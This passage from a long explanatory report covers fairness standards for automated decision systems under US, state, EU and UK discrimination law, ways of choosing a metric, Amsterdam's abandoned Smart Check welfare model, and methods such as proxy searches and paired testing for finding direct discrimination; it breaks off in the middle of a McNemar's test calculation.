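The constitutional question is more open, and nobody can say with confidence how the present Court would answer it. The critics say the office identified no evidence that disparate impact law pushes employers into race-based decisions, and that it relies on an opinion no other justice joined. They also distinguish *Callais*, which concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing congressional districts, and argue that many Supreme Court decisions have applied both parts of Title VII without finding a conflict with equal protection. *Ricci* is a real example of the pressure the office describes, but one example can't show how common that pressure is. The *Ricci* majority expressly declined to decide whether fear of disparate impact liability could ever justify race-based action under the Constitution.

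The critics also call disparate impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers, and they fear that the office's reading would let employers use untested tools. The danger is greater with a screen learned from data than with a diploma requirement, because the screen's developer may not know why it rejects more people from one group. But the validation the guidelines demand may miss the bias in a screen trained on biased reviews, because the screen's scores will correlate well with those reviews.

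### What survives in American law

An opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel does not amend Title VII or bind the courts, as Husch Blackwell stresses. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, and judges will apply the 1991 test and the Supreme Court's precedents. In 2025, a federal court in California allowed older job applicants in *Mobley v. Workday* to pursue a collective claim that screening tools from the software company Workday disadvantaged people over 40. The Justice Department's opinion expressly does not address age claims. Plaintiffs can also still bring disparate impact claims over housing, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself, and an agency cannot change that law by withdrawing its own rules.

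The *Uniform Guidelines* are less secure because the EEOC plans to rescind them. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the final rescission was planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, with a separate proposal to end the related record-keeping duties. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. No final rule appears to have been issued by early December, so the guidelines still stand for now.

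Federal agencies have already withdrawn other guidance. The EEOC withdrew its guidelines on voluntary affirmative action in July, and in October it announced that it had rescinded its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, in which it had warned employers that criminal background checks could have an unlawful disparate impact. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal government, has deleted the *Uniform Guidelines* from its regulations, though it still requires job-related selection methods based on sound job analysis. That change took effect on 31 July and has limited practical impact on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

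Rescinding the guidelines could leave a cautious employer worse off. The defence of business necessity is in the statute and will remain, but the guidelines gave employers an accepted way to prove it. The National Law Review says courts may continue to find the same validation principles persuasive, and advises employers to keep their studies and workforce data. The guidelines also contain the closest equivalent in American employment law to a sufficiency standard. They treat a test as potentially unfair if one group scores lower and the difference in scores doesn't correspond to a difference in job performance. A score calibrated within groups would normally avoid this problem.

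### State laws

Several states have kept or strengthened their own disparate impact rules. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted regulations under its Law Against Discrimination that cover employment, housing, lending and public services, and apply to automated tools as well as human decisions. A practice with a disparate impact is unlawful unless it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest. Even a necessary practice can be unlawful if there is a less discriminatory alternative. This standard is much stricter than the Justice Department's reading of Title VII. An employer in New Jersey could not defend an AI screening tool merely by arguing that it is a plausible way to find good staff.

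California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, which took effect in October 2025, confirm that the state's ban on discrimination, including disparate impact, applies to software that ranks or screens applicants. Employers must keep the related records for four years. The regulations don't require a bias test, but a court may consider whether the employer ran one, how good it was, and what the employer did about the results. New York City does require an annual bias audit of some hiring tools.

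Colorado, by contrast, postponed its 2024 AI Act and then repealed it in 2026, before its main duties took effect. The act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which covered both unlawful treatment and unlawful impact. Users would also have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. The replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027, mainly keeps the disclosure duties. Organisations must tell people when an automated system plays a material part in an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain it and give the person a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

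These rights help someone whose file contains an error. They are much less useful for finding a disparate impact, because an explanation given to one applicant doesn't show how the system treats everyone else. Colorado's general discrimination laws still apply, but they don't require an organisation to look for a disparity before someone complains.

### Direct and indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

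European law distinguishes more sharply between the two kinds of discrimination. An organisation generally cannot justify direct discrimination, even if using the protected attribute would be useful, and a good motive is not a defence. There are exceptions, such as a genuine occupational requirement, and an employer can justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way of reaching a legitimate aim. Using a criterion that matches a protected attribute closely enough can also count as direct discrimination, even if the organisation never records the attribute.

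This rule can conflict with calibration. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums when the statistics showed different risks. Since December 2012, insurers in the EU have had to ignore sex when setting an individual's price, even if that makes the price a less accurate estimate of the risk. A European insurer that used separate risk tools for women and men, as in the Wisconsin approach, would face the same objection.

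Under Directive 2000/43/EC, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion would put people of one racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage", unless the organisation can show a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. British courts apply a similar test under the Equality Act 2010. They weigh the harm to the group against the organisation's need and consider whether a less harmful method would have met that need.

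In Britain, once a claimant has shown the disadvantage, the organisation has to justify its choice, including its decision not to use a method that causes less disadvantage. In the hiring example, a British employer would have to explain why it used the original screen if it could have used the work sample. Under American law, the rejected applicant would have to prove that the work sample was just as good. A proportionality test might also require the employer to accept a small loss of accuracy, whereas on the Justice Department's reading any such loss would defeat the American claim.

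Neither EU nor UK law sets a numerical threshold for a particular disadvantage. Courts consider the size of the gap, how many people it affects and how likely it is to have arisen by chance. Organisations therefore have no safe figure to aim for, but a court also cannot dismiss a serious disparity just because a ratio is slightly above a cutoff such as 0.8.

A claimant doesn't have to explain why a disparity exists, which matters when it's hard to tell how an AI system reaches its decisions. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be promoted. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants needed to show only that the test put the group at a disadvantage, not the reason for it. An employer can still prove that a particular candidate failed for an unrelated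 reason, such as not turning up. By the same logic, someone who challenges an AI screening tool wouldn't need to discover which features caused the gap, but she would need the selection figures for each group.

The EU directives prohibit race discrimination in work, education, housing and services, and sex discrimination in work and most goods and services. For religion, age, disability and sexual orientation, the main directive covers only employment and training. If a lender's model rejected Muslims at a higher rate than other applicants, a claimant might have to rely on national law or show that the model also disadvantaged an ethnic group.

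British public bodies also have a duty to consider how their policies affect equality, even when no one has proved discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by using live facial recognition without doing enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court reached this ruling without finding that the software was biased.

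### The bias duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties that apply before a system harms anyone. It lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to education and public benefits, and several kinds of police work. Anyone who develops a system for one of these uses must examine the training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. If a system continues to learn after its release, the developer must limit the risk that biased outputs become future inputs, as can happen in predictive policing. Article 4a covers the use of sensitive data to look for bias.

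Public bodies and some private users, including lenders that assess people's credit, must also assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they use it. The act gives people a right to an explanation of many high-risk decisions that affect them.

The act doesn't specify a fairness standard or how large a gap between groups is acceptable. A developer could compare groups by selection rates, error rates or calibration, and would still have to decide which gaps count as bias. The reference to unlawful discrimination helps somewhat, because it brings in the legal tests for direct and indirect discrimination, but those tests depend on the aim and context of a particular decision. A developer that sells one hiring system to hundreds of employers can't know in advance whether each will have a proportionate reason for using it.

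The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices that already have their own safety rules. Existing discrimination law still applies. A recruiter in France or Germany is already liable if an AI system it uses discriminates, even though the system's developer doesn't yet have to meet the act's requirements on data.

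Conditional demographic parity is the fairness standard closest to what most disparate impact law requires. The match is approximate because courts decide which factors an organisation may take into account and how large a gap between groups is acceptable after accounting for them.

| Law | Test | Nearest formal standard |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, disparate treatment | Would the person have got a better decision but for the protected attribute? | Counterfactual fairness, but with qualifications held fixed |
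| Title VII, disparate impact | Disparate impact, business necessity, alternative practice | Conditional demographic parity, where the condition is a job-related factor |
| Title VII, on the Justice Department's reading | Do the effects strongly suggest intentional discrimination? | None for effects alone |
| US Constitution, for public bodies | Discriminatory purpose | None for effects alone |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under the July 2026 rule | Worse treatment because of a protected attribute | Counterfactual fairness, with finances held fixed |
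| Fair Housing Act | Disparate impact, valid interest, alternative practice | Conditional demographic parity |
| New Jersey regulations | Disparate impact, necessity for a substantial interest, alternative practice | Conditional demographic parity, with a narrower choice of conditions |
| EU and UK direct discrimination | Less favourable treatment because of a protected attribute, mostly without a defence | Counterfactual fairness, with relevant circumstances held fixed |
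| EU and UK indirect discrimination | Particular disadvantage, without a proportionate justification | Conditional demographic parity, with no fixed tolerance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Examination of data and appropriate measures against bias | None named |

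## How should an organisation choose the standard for its own use?

Discrimination law rules out some ways of making decisions, but it rarely specifies which fairness standard an organisation must meet. Technical standards on bias leave the choice open too. ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) explains several fairness standards but, as a technical report, contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) covers ways to reduce unwanted bias at each stage of development. IEEE 7003 (2024) has developers keep a "bias profile", a running record of whom the system could affect, which biases they considered and what they did about them. None of the three prescribes a metric or a maximum gap between groups.

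To support the EU's AI Act, the European standards bodies are drafting another document, prEN 18283, on managing bias. Once the European Commission formally recognises such a standard, the law presumes that developers who follow it meet the duties it covers. The final text could therefore matter more than the other three. But the act covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, and no single metric would suit them all.

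### Nine questions, in order

An organisation can choose a standard by answering the following questions. The order matters because an early answer can make a later question unnecessary.

1. What does the law fix? A US employer may not set different cutoffs by race, for example, so it can discard any standard that it could meet only in that way. This is also the time to ask whether to use an AI system for the decision at all.

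2. Does the decision help people or penalise them? An interview or a loan helps, while a fraud investigation or detention penalises. Wrongful refusal is usually the main harm when a decision helps, and wrongful selection when it penalises.

3. Who bears each kind of error? A bad hire costs the employer money, but a bad loan can also ruin the borrower. City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) advises developers to begin here, by naming the groups a system could harm and the kinds of harm, before they consider any metric.

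4. Are places limited? Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, warn that some metrics are of little use when an organisation can help only a small fraction of the people in need. Suppose the employer in the hiring example has 100 interviews, and gives 80 to suited people from group A and 20 to suited people from group B. It turns away 84% of suited applicants in A and 93% in B, which look similar. But a suited applicant from A is 2.4 times as likely to get an interview (16% against 6.7%). When places are scarce, the ratio of true positive rates is more informative than the ratio of false negative rates.

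5. Can the label be trusted? If the label is managers' reviews, someone else should reassess a sample. Replacing a bad label may do more good than any fairness constraint, as it did for the health programme that had predicted cost. If no better label exists, measured error rates mean little, and the organisation has to rely on selection rates or do without the system.

6. Which groups should be compared? The list should include the groups the law protects, combinations of them that are large enough to measure, and any other group the system could plausibly harm, such as parents in a benefits system.

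7. How large a gap is tolerable? It helps to convert the gap into people. If the true positive rate in group B were five points too low, 15 of its 300 suited applicants would lose an interview. The answer depends on how much they lose, and on how large a gap could easily arise by chance.

8. Which second standard should the organisation monitor? Any single standard can be met in a bad way. The documentation of a widely used toolkit, Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, repeats the warning that a company can select carelessly in one group and still have equal selection rates. Monitoring true positive rates as well would expose this.

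9. Who decides, and where do they record the reasons? Rodolfa and colleagues want data scientists, decision makers and the people affected to discuss the choice together. They suggest doing so with preliminary results to hand, because people find it hard to agree on a definition of fairness in the abstract. The organisation should then fix the standard and the tolerance before the final test, or someone could pick whichever standard the system happens to pass. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021), in *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair*, propose publishing every step of the choice with the reason for it.

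### Three published decision trees

Several groups have arranged questions like these into decision trees, flow charts that end in a named standard. Rodolfa and colleagues developed the Fairness Tree for Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for bias audits. The tree's first question is whether the user cares about representation or about errors. Users who choose representation then decide between equal numbers from each group and numbers proportional to each group's size.

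Users who choose to compare errors then say whether the decision is punitive or assistive. If it is punitive, they choose whether to compare each group's false positives as a share of the whole group, of the people in it who did nothing to warrant the decision, or of the people in it who were selected. If it is assistive, they make a similar choice about false negatives, except that when the organisation can help only a few of those in need, the tree leads to equal true positive rates.

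The Fairness Compass, which Ruf and Detyniecki, researchers at the insurer AXA, present in *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), has more steps:

- Does a policy, such as a quota, require equal representation?
- If not, are the groups' base rates equal, or should the organisation treat them as equal?
- Does a reliable record of the true outcome exist, or do the labels reflect biased human judgement?
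- Do any legitimate factors explain a difference between groups?
- Does fairness depend more on precision (the share of selected people who truly have the outcome) or on recall (the true positive rate)?
- Does the system produce a score or a decision, and which errors matter most?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, or if the labels are untrustworthy, the questions lead to standards based on selection rates. For the question about precision and recall, Ruf and Detyniecki's rule of thumb is that precision often matters more when a positive prediction leads to a penalty, and recall when it leads to help.

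The AI Verify Foundation, which maintains a Singaporean toolkit for testing AI systems, shortened the Aequitas tree to three questions. The user first chooses between equal representation, wrong predictions and correct predictions, and then says whose treatment matters most, such as qualified people who miss an opportunity. Finally, the user says whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. In the foundation's hiring example, the user chooses correct predictions and qualified candidates, and answers no to the last question because a person makes the final decision. These answers lead to equal true positive rates. The guide's list of metrics swaps the definitions of the false positive and false negative rates, so users should check the formulas.

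For a user who cares about errors and trusts the labels, the trees lead to these standards:

| Decision | Aequitas tree | Fairness Compass | AI Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring screen with few interviews | Equal opportunity | Equal opportunity | Equal opportunity |
| Welfare fraud check | Equal false positives, measured in one of three ways | Predictive parity | Equal false positive rates, if a person makes the final decision |
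| Disease screen with follow-up for everyone | Equal false negatives, measured in one of three ways | Equal opportunity, or equalised odds if false alarms matter too | Equal opportunity |

In all the trees, the user must choose between equal selection rates and equal errors, and which errors to equalise depends on who gets hurt. The trees mostly lead to the same standards for decisions that help people. They differ on penalties, where one tree leads to predictive parity and another to equal false positive rates. Those two standards conflict when base rates differ.

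AI Verify's last question is also a weak basis for choosing between such standards, because a human interviewer who sees only the candidates the model passed can't reconsider a suitable applicant it rejected.

### Labels and values in the trees

AI Verify's tree takes the label as given. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Select fairness metrics using fairness tree*, users first type names for the "qualified group" and the "unqualified group", and the software then offers metrics based on that division. If managers had overlooked suitable people in group B, the tool would count those people as unqualified and could miss a gap in true positive rates. Rodolfa and colleagues discuss biased labels at length and warn that their metrics apply only to the labels the user has.

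The Fairness Compass includes a question about whether the labels are reliable, but it comes after users have already had to judge whether the base rates derived from those labels differ. If the labels are bad, the Compass recommends standards based on selection rates, but without a label, nobody can tell whether the right people were selected from each group.

A deeper difficulty is that the first answer settles much of the moral argument. Someone who chooses "errors" over "representation" has already rejected the case for selecting groups equally to make up for past injustice. The Compass leaves more room for that case because it accepts historical discrimination as a reason to treat base rates as equal. However, it also accepts faulty data as a reason to do so, although the two problems need different remedies. An employer with faulty reviews should correct them, whereas one with accurate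 reviews and applicants from bad schools has to decide how much accuracy to give up for equal representation.

In *What is the Fairness Tree?*, Cheng sensibly advises users who can't answer a question to follow one branch to its end, go back and follow the other, and then rank the two standards they reach. In the hiring example, the employer would see that equal selection rates with careful selection mean 36 fewer suited people among 880. The employer would still have to decide whether that loss is acceptable, but people can debate that figure more usefully than the word "representation".

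### A hiring screen, a fraud check and a disease screen

The employer in the hiring example offers something people want, so its main concern is suited applicants who are not offered an interview. Interviews are limited, and interviewing an unsuited applicant takes up only some of the employer's time. If an independent reassessment supports the managers' reviews, the employer should choose equal opportunity, because suited applicants have the strongest claim to an interview and should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. It should monitor selection rates as its second standard, because disparate impact law starts from them.

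The screen meets the first standard, but its impact ratio is low, so the employer should look for alternatives such as the work-sample test described earlier. That test's true positive rates are 77% in A and 85% in B, a gap that would exceed a five-point tolerance. The employer should still adopt the test and record why it accepted the gap, because keeping the original screen could be unlawful.

A welfare fraud investigation penalises people even when it finds nothing, because investigators can demand bank statements and visit homes. People whose applications were in order have the strongest complaint. A city should therefore choose equal false positive rates, so that honest applicants in every group run the same risk of investigation. As a second standard, it should compare the share of flagged people who had done nothing wrong across groups, since a much higher share in one group may mean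 that the system flags people in that group on weaker evidence.

Investigators learn the truth only about the applications they examine. To estimate a false positive rate, the city would also have to check a random sample of the applications that the system didn't flag. Those checks burden honest people too, so they should be as light as possible.

For a disease screen, Ruf and Detyniecki use a rapid Covid test as their example and compare people under 60 with older people. A missed infection can harm the patient and spread to others, whereas a false alarm mostly just leads to a second test. The number of positive results doesn't need to be limited if everyone who tests positive can have that second test. The label is unusually good because a PCR laboratory test detects the virus accurately and involves no subjective judgement. The disease may really be more common in one age group, so there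 is no reason to want equal rates of positive results.

The clinic should choose equal opportunity, which here means finding the same share of infections in each age group, because missed infections do the most harm. If the test finds 95% of infections in younger people and 85% in older people, the clinic should improve the test for older people or lower their threshold, rather than make the test worse for younger people. The second standard should be equal false positive rates, because a lower threshold sends more healthy older people for a second test.

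### What people choose when asked

In the examples above, an expert could answer every question without consulting anyone affected. In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people without AI expertise to make the choices. The participants were of ten nationalities, and about half had applied for a loan. Each spent nearly two hours with a researcher and a program that explained a credit model trained on 1,000 German records. They chose which features to check for unfairness, a metric for each, and the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. They could also invent their own metrics.

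The analysis covers 26 of the 30 people. The other four cared about whether the model used the right facts to judge what people could afford, not about how its results differed between groups. The 26 chose about six features each, most often gender and being a foreign worker (21 people each), followed by age (20). But 15 also wanted to check whether the model treated people differently for having registered a telephone number, which no discrimination law covers. After working with the metrics, ten people reordered their priorities.

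The participants made 128 pairings of a feature with a metric:

| Metric | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A metric of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional demographic parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, whereas experts often apply one metric to everything. The participants were also strict, accepting average deviations of about 3% to 6% for the most common pairings of metric and feature, compared with the 10% or 20% that developers often allow.

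These results don't show that the public prefers counterfactual fairness as Kusner and colleagues define it. The program used a simpler test, which changes one feature and keeps everything else about the person the same. A model that never receives the feature passes this test, even if it uses strong proxies for it. The strict tolerances would also be hard to apply. Participants looked at results for 200 applicants, and even with two groups of 100, chance alone could easily produce a gap of six points. Most of the participants were under 30 and had degrees, and none had a real loan at stake.

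The study gives better evidence about which groups and harms people care about. An organisation can ask about those without teaching anyone the metrics, which nine participants found took considerable time and effort to understand. Officials shouldn't guess the answers, however. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes research in which people who don't receive welfare benefits overestimated how much recipients trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for realistic guesses.

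### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's city government followed most of the published advice on fair AI and still abandoned its system, Smart Check. A joint journalistic investigation produced two detailed accounts, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year a national scandal broke over an algorithm used to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

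Caseworkers in Amsterdam decided which welfare applications to send to investigators, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model that would flag fewer people and be right more often. Its model, Smart Check, scored each application on 15 facts, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and flagged any score above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check the flag, another would investigate, and a third would decide the application.

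The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that judging whether an application was "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. That label was also too common in the training data. More than half the cases had it, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

The city consulted its data protection officer, the consultancy Deloitte and others, who approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that included benefit recipients, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It argued that a system affecting everyone's rights was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead and did not tell its elected council about the project until March 2023, the month it planned to start the pilot.

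As its fairness standard, the city chose an equal false positive share, meaning that the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of everyone in each group. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected a comparison of how often flags were wrong because they thought it measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model:

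| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among the whole group (the city's standard) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch applicants. A city that had followed the Fairness Compass to predictive parity would have tried to correct the model in the opposite direction.

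The city's standard, the false positive share, also made the problem look smaller than the false positive rate did. The figures imply that about 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch ones had the "investigation-worthy" label, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. Even if the city had equalised the false positive share, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have been about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one. Among ordinary applications, where far fewer need investigating, the two measures would show nearly the same disparity. The city's measure is also easier to calculate, because it doesn't require knowing which unflagged applicants needed investigating.

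In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured bias in its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do, and found that caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

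The developers reweighted the training data so that the model would learn a weaker link between non-Western nationality and problems. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and they did the opposite among the other cases. The false positive shares became almost equal. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and the gap between parents and people without children grew. The city had not checked results for parents. Lighthouse Reports calls the conflict between measures mathematically guaranteed, although the theorems rule out only exact equality.

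Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off without anyone noticing. The city considered the results good enough for a pilot on live applications in 2023. The pilot ran from April to July according to the official register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports.

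When the model processed nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reversed. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at finding applications that needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could have raised, but found no clear cause for the reversal. Chance may have contributed. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap that large would occur about one time in six without any underlying bias.

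The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

After the decision, applications went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times. The city's experience is a reason to measure the existing process first and compare any new system with it rather than with perfect fairness.

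Others think the mistake came earlier, in using an algorithm for this purpose. Van Trigt (2026) reports that Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling by governments. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher, finds the question difficult, and suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that preventing fraud might be a better aim than detecting it. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system would offer help instead of starting an investigation, so its false positives would do much less harm.

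## How is direct discrimination by an AI system detected?

Amsterdam found that its Smart Check model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others. To detect direct discrimination, an auditor needs to know whether the model would have treated a particular applicant differently if she had held another nationality, which those error rates could not show. The auditor can investigate this by inspecting the system's inputs, submitting matched pairs of cases, or building a causal model of the decisions.

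### Inspecting the inputs

The quickest check is to read the system's list of features. If the protected attribute is on it, the auditor changes the attribute's value in a sample of cases, reruns the system and sees whether anyone's result gets worse. The attribute's presence proves little by itself, because UK law has no general ban on knowing or considering one (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024, *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*).

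Leaving a protected attribute out of a system's inputs does little to rule out direct discrimination, at least in Europe. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* that lawyers have relied too heavily on indirect discrimination when dealing with AI. They argue that some biased algorithms discriminate directly, which would leave the employers that use them almost no defence.

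Part of the argument concerns features so closely tied to a protected attribute that using one amounts to using the other. It rests on cases about ordinary human rules, which Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) review in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*:

| Case | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Dekker* (EU, 1990) | Pregnancy | Direct discrimination by sex |
| *James v Eastleigh* (UK, 1990) | Free swimming from state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men | Direct discrimination by sex |
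| *Maruko* (EU, 2008) | Marriage, where same-sex couples could not marry | Direct discrimination by sexual orientation |
| *Jyske Finans* (EU, 2017) | Country of birth | Too weak a link to ethnic origin |
| *WABE* (EU, 2021) | Ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief at work | Liable to be direct discrimination by religion |

In the swimming case, a council meant to help pensioners and had no wish to harm men. The House of Lords held that its motive was irrelevant. According to XpertHR's *Sex discrimination*, the crucial question was whether the man would have received the same treatment but for his sex.

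Courts have not said exactly how close the link between a criterion and a protected attribute must be. British judges require an "exact correspondence", meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, although it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The pool's policy met this test because it cost only men money, even though it affected only those aged 60 to 64. The EU's Court of Justice was looser in *WABE*, since someone might wear a large badge for political rather than religious reasons. Weerts and colleagues suggest that a "but for" question explains most of the cases. A woman could say that she would not be pregnant but for her sex. A correlation alone would not support that kind of claim, so a postcode where 90% of residents belong to one ethnic group would probably not qualify on this view. However, Kelly-Lyth (2023) notes in *Algorithmic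 discrimination at work* that the Court has never ruled on whether an overlap of 80% or 90% is enough.

The Court returned to the subject in December 2025, in a case about a Danish law that requires less public family housing in certain poor districts where more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Some tenants faced eviction as a result. According to the CJEU's press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), nationality or country of birth alone cannot establish someone's ethnic origin. But a criterion can be inseparable from ethnic origin even if it covers several ethnic groups, and the documents prepared for the law may help to prove this connection. A greater risk of losing one's home can count as less favourable treatment.

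The Court left the decision to the Danish judges. Its adviser, the Advocate General, had concluded that the law did discriminate directly, but the Court did not fully adopt that opinion, as the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2026) explains. The case matters for AI because many models use features that describe a neighbourhood rather than a person. A feature such as "share of residents born in non-Western countries" would be open to the same challenge.

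### Finding hidden stand-ins

To find such features, Weerts and colleagues ask separately whether a feature could stand in for the attribute and whether the system uses it to someone's disadvantage. They illustrate the search with Adult, the US income dataset, which has a column for each person's relationship to the head of the household. On a scale from 0 (no connection with sex) to 1 (a perfect connection), this column scores only 0.27, because categories such as "unmarried" include both sexes. An auditor who looked only at this score could miss that some categories almost always indicate one sex. A table of the individual categories shows that all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as husbands are men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women.

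A perfect match in the data can also be a coincidence. All 23 people in the data who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a court would accept this as an inextricable link, because the sample is tiny and the Court held in *Jyske Finans* that a country's citizens don't all share one ethnic origin. Auditors who search thousands of combinations will find many such coincidences.

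A combination of features can also be a stand-in for a protected attribute. If a boys' school began to admit girls in 2005, neither the school's name nor a graduation date alone identifies men, but the school's name with a date before 2005 does. Auditors can look for these combinations by training a second model to predict the attribute from the features. This model should be the same type as the system, so that it can learn any combination the system could.

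The auditor then changes the suspect feature and reruns the system. In a credit model, for example, she could change "wife" to "husband" and see whether the score rises. A stand-in must have had a significant influence on the worse result, but it doesn't have to be the only or main reason for it. Changing the feature is harder in photographs, because nobody can be sure that altering the pixels that convey skin colour leaves everything else about a face unchanged.

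Adams-Prassl and colleagues argue, more boldly, that an algorithm also discriminates directly when it automates recruiters' bias, for example by learning to prefer traits more common in men from the choices of recruiters who favoured men for years. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* describes a fairly clear example, Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Kelly-Lyth imagines a less clear case, in which a tool rewards slow speech and active verbs. Those habits may help to sell things, or they may predict sales only because clients prefer men.

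Campbell and Smith (2022) argue in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination* that someone discriminates directly only if she regards the protected attribute as a reason for the worse treatment. This narrower account is hard to apply to software, which doesn't regard anything as a reason, and it would leave most learned bias to the law of indirect discrimination. It also fits poorly with the swimming case, because the council was thinking about pensioners, not men. Existing cases therefore firmly support the claim about exact stand-ins, but the claim about learned bias remains largely a proposal.

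### Submitting the same case twice

In paired testing, the auditor submits the same application twice, changing only the protected attribute or something that signals it, and counts the pairs in which the decision changes. This doesn't require access to the system's features. Researchers first used paired tests on human employers. In the best-known study, published in 2003, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. Software is easier to test than a human recruiter, who may recognise a résumé she has already seen.

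Suppose the employer in the hiring example takes 400 applications from group B and resubmits each with a name typical of group A:

| | Selected under original name | Rejected under original name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected under group A name | 140 | 28 | 168 |
| Rejected under group A name | 12 | 220 | 232 |
| Total | 152 | 248 | 400 |

The selection rate rises from 38% to 42%. To find out whether this could be chance, the employer can use McNemar's test, which ignores the 360 pairs with the same result and considers only the 40 that changed. If the names made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12 is

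2 × [C(40, 28) + C(40, 29) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.017,

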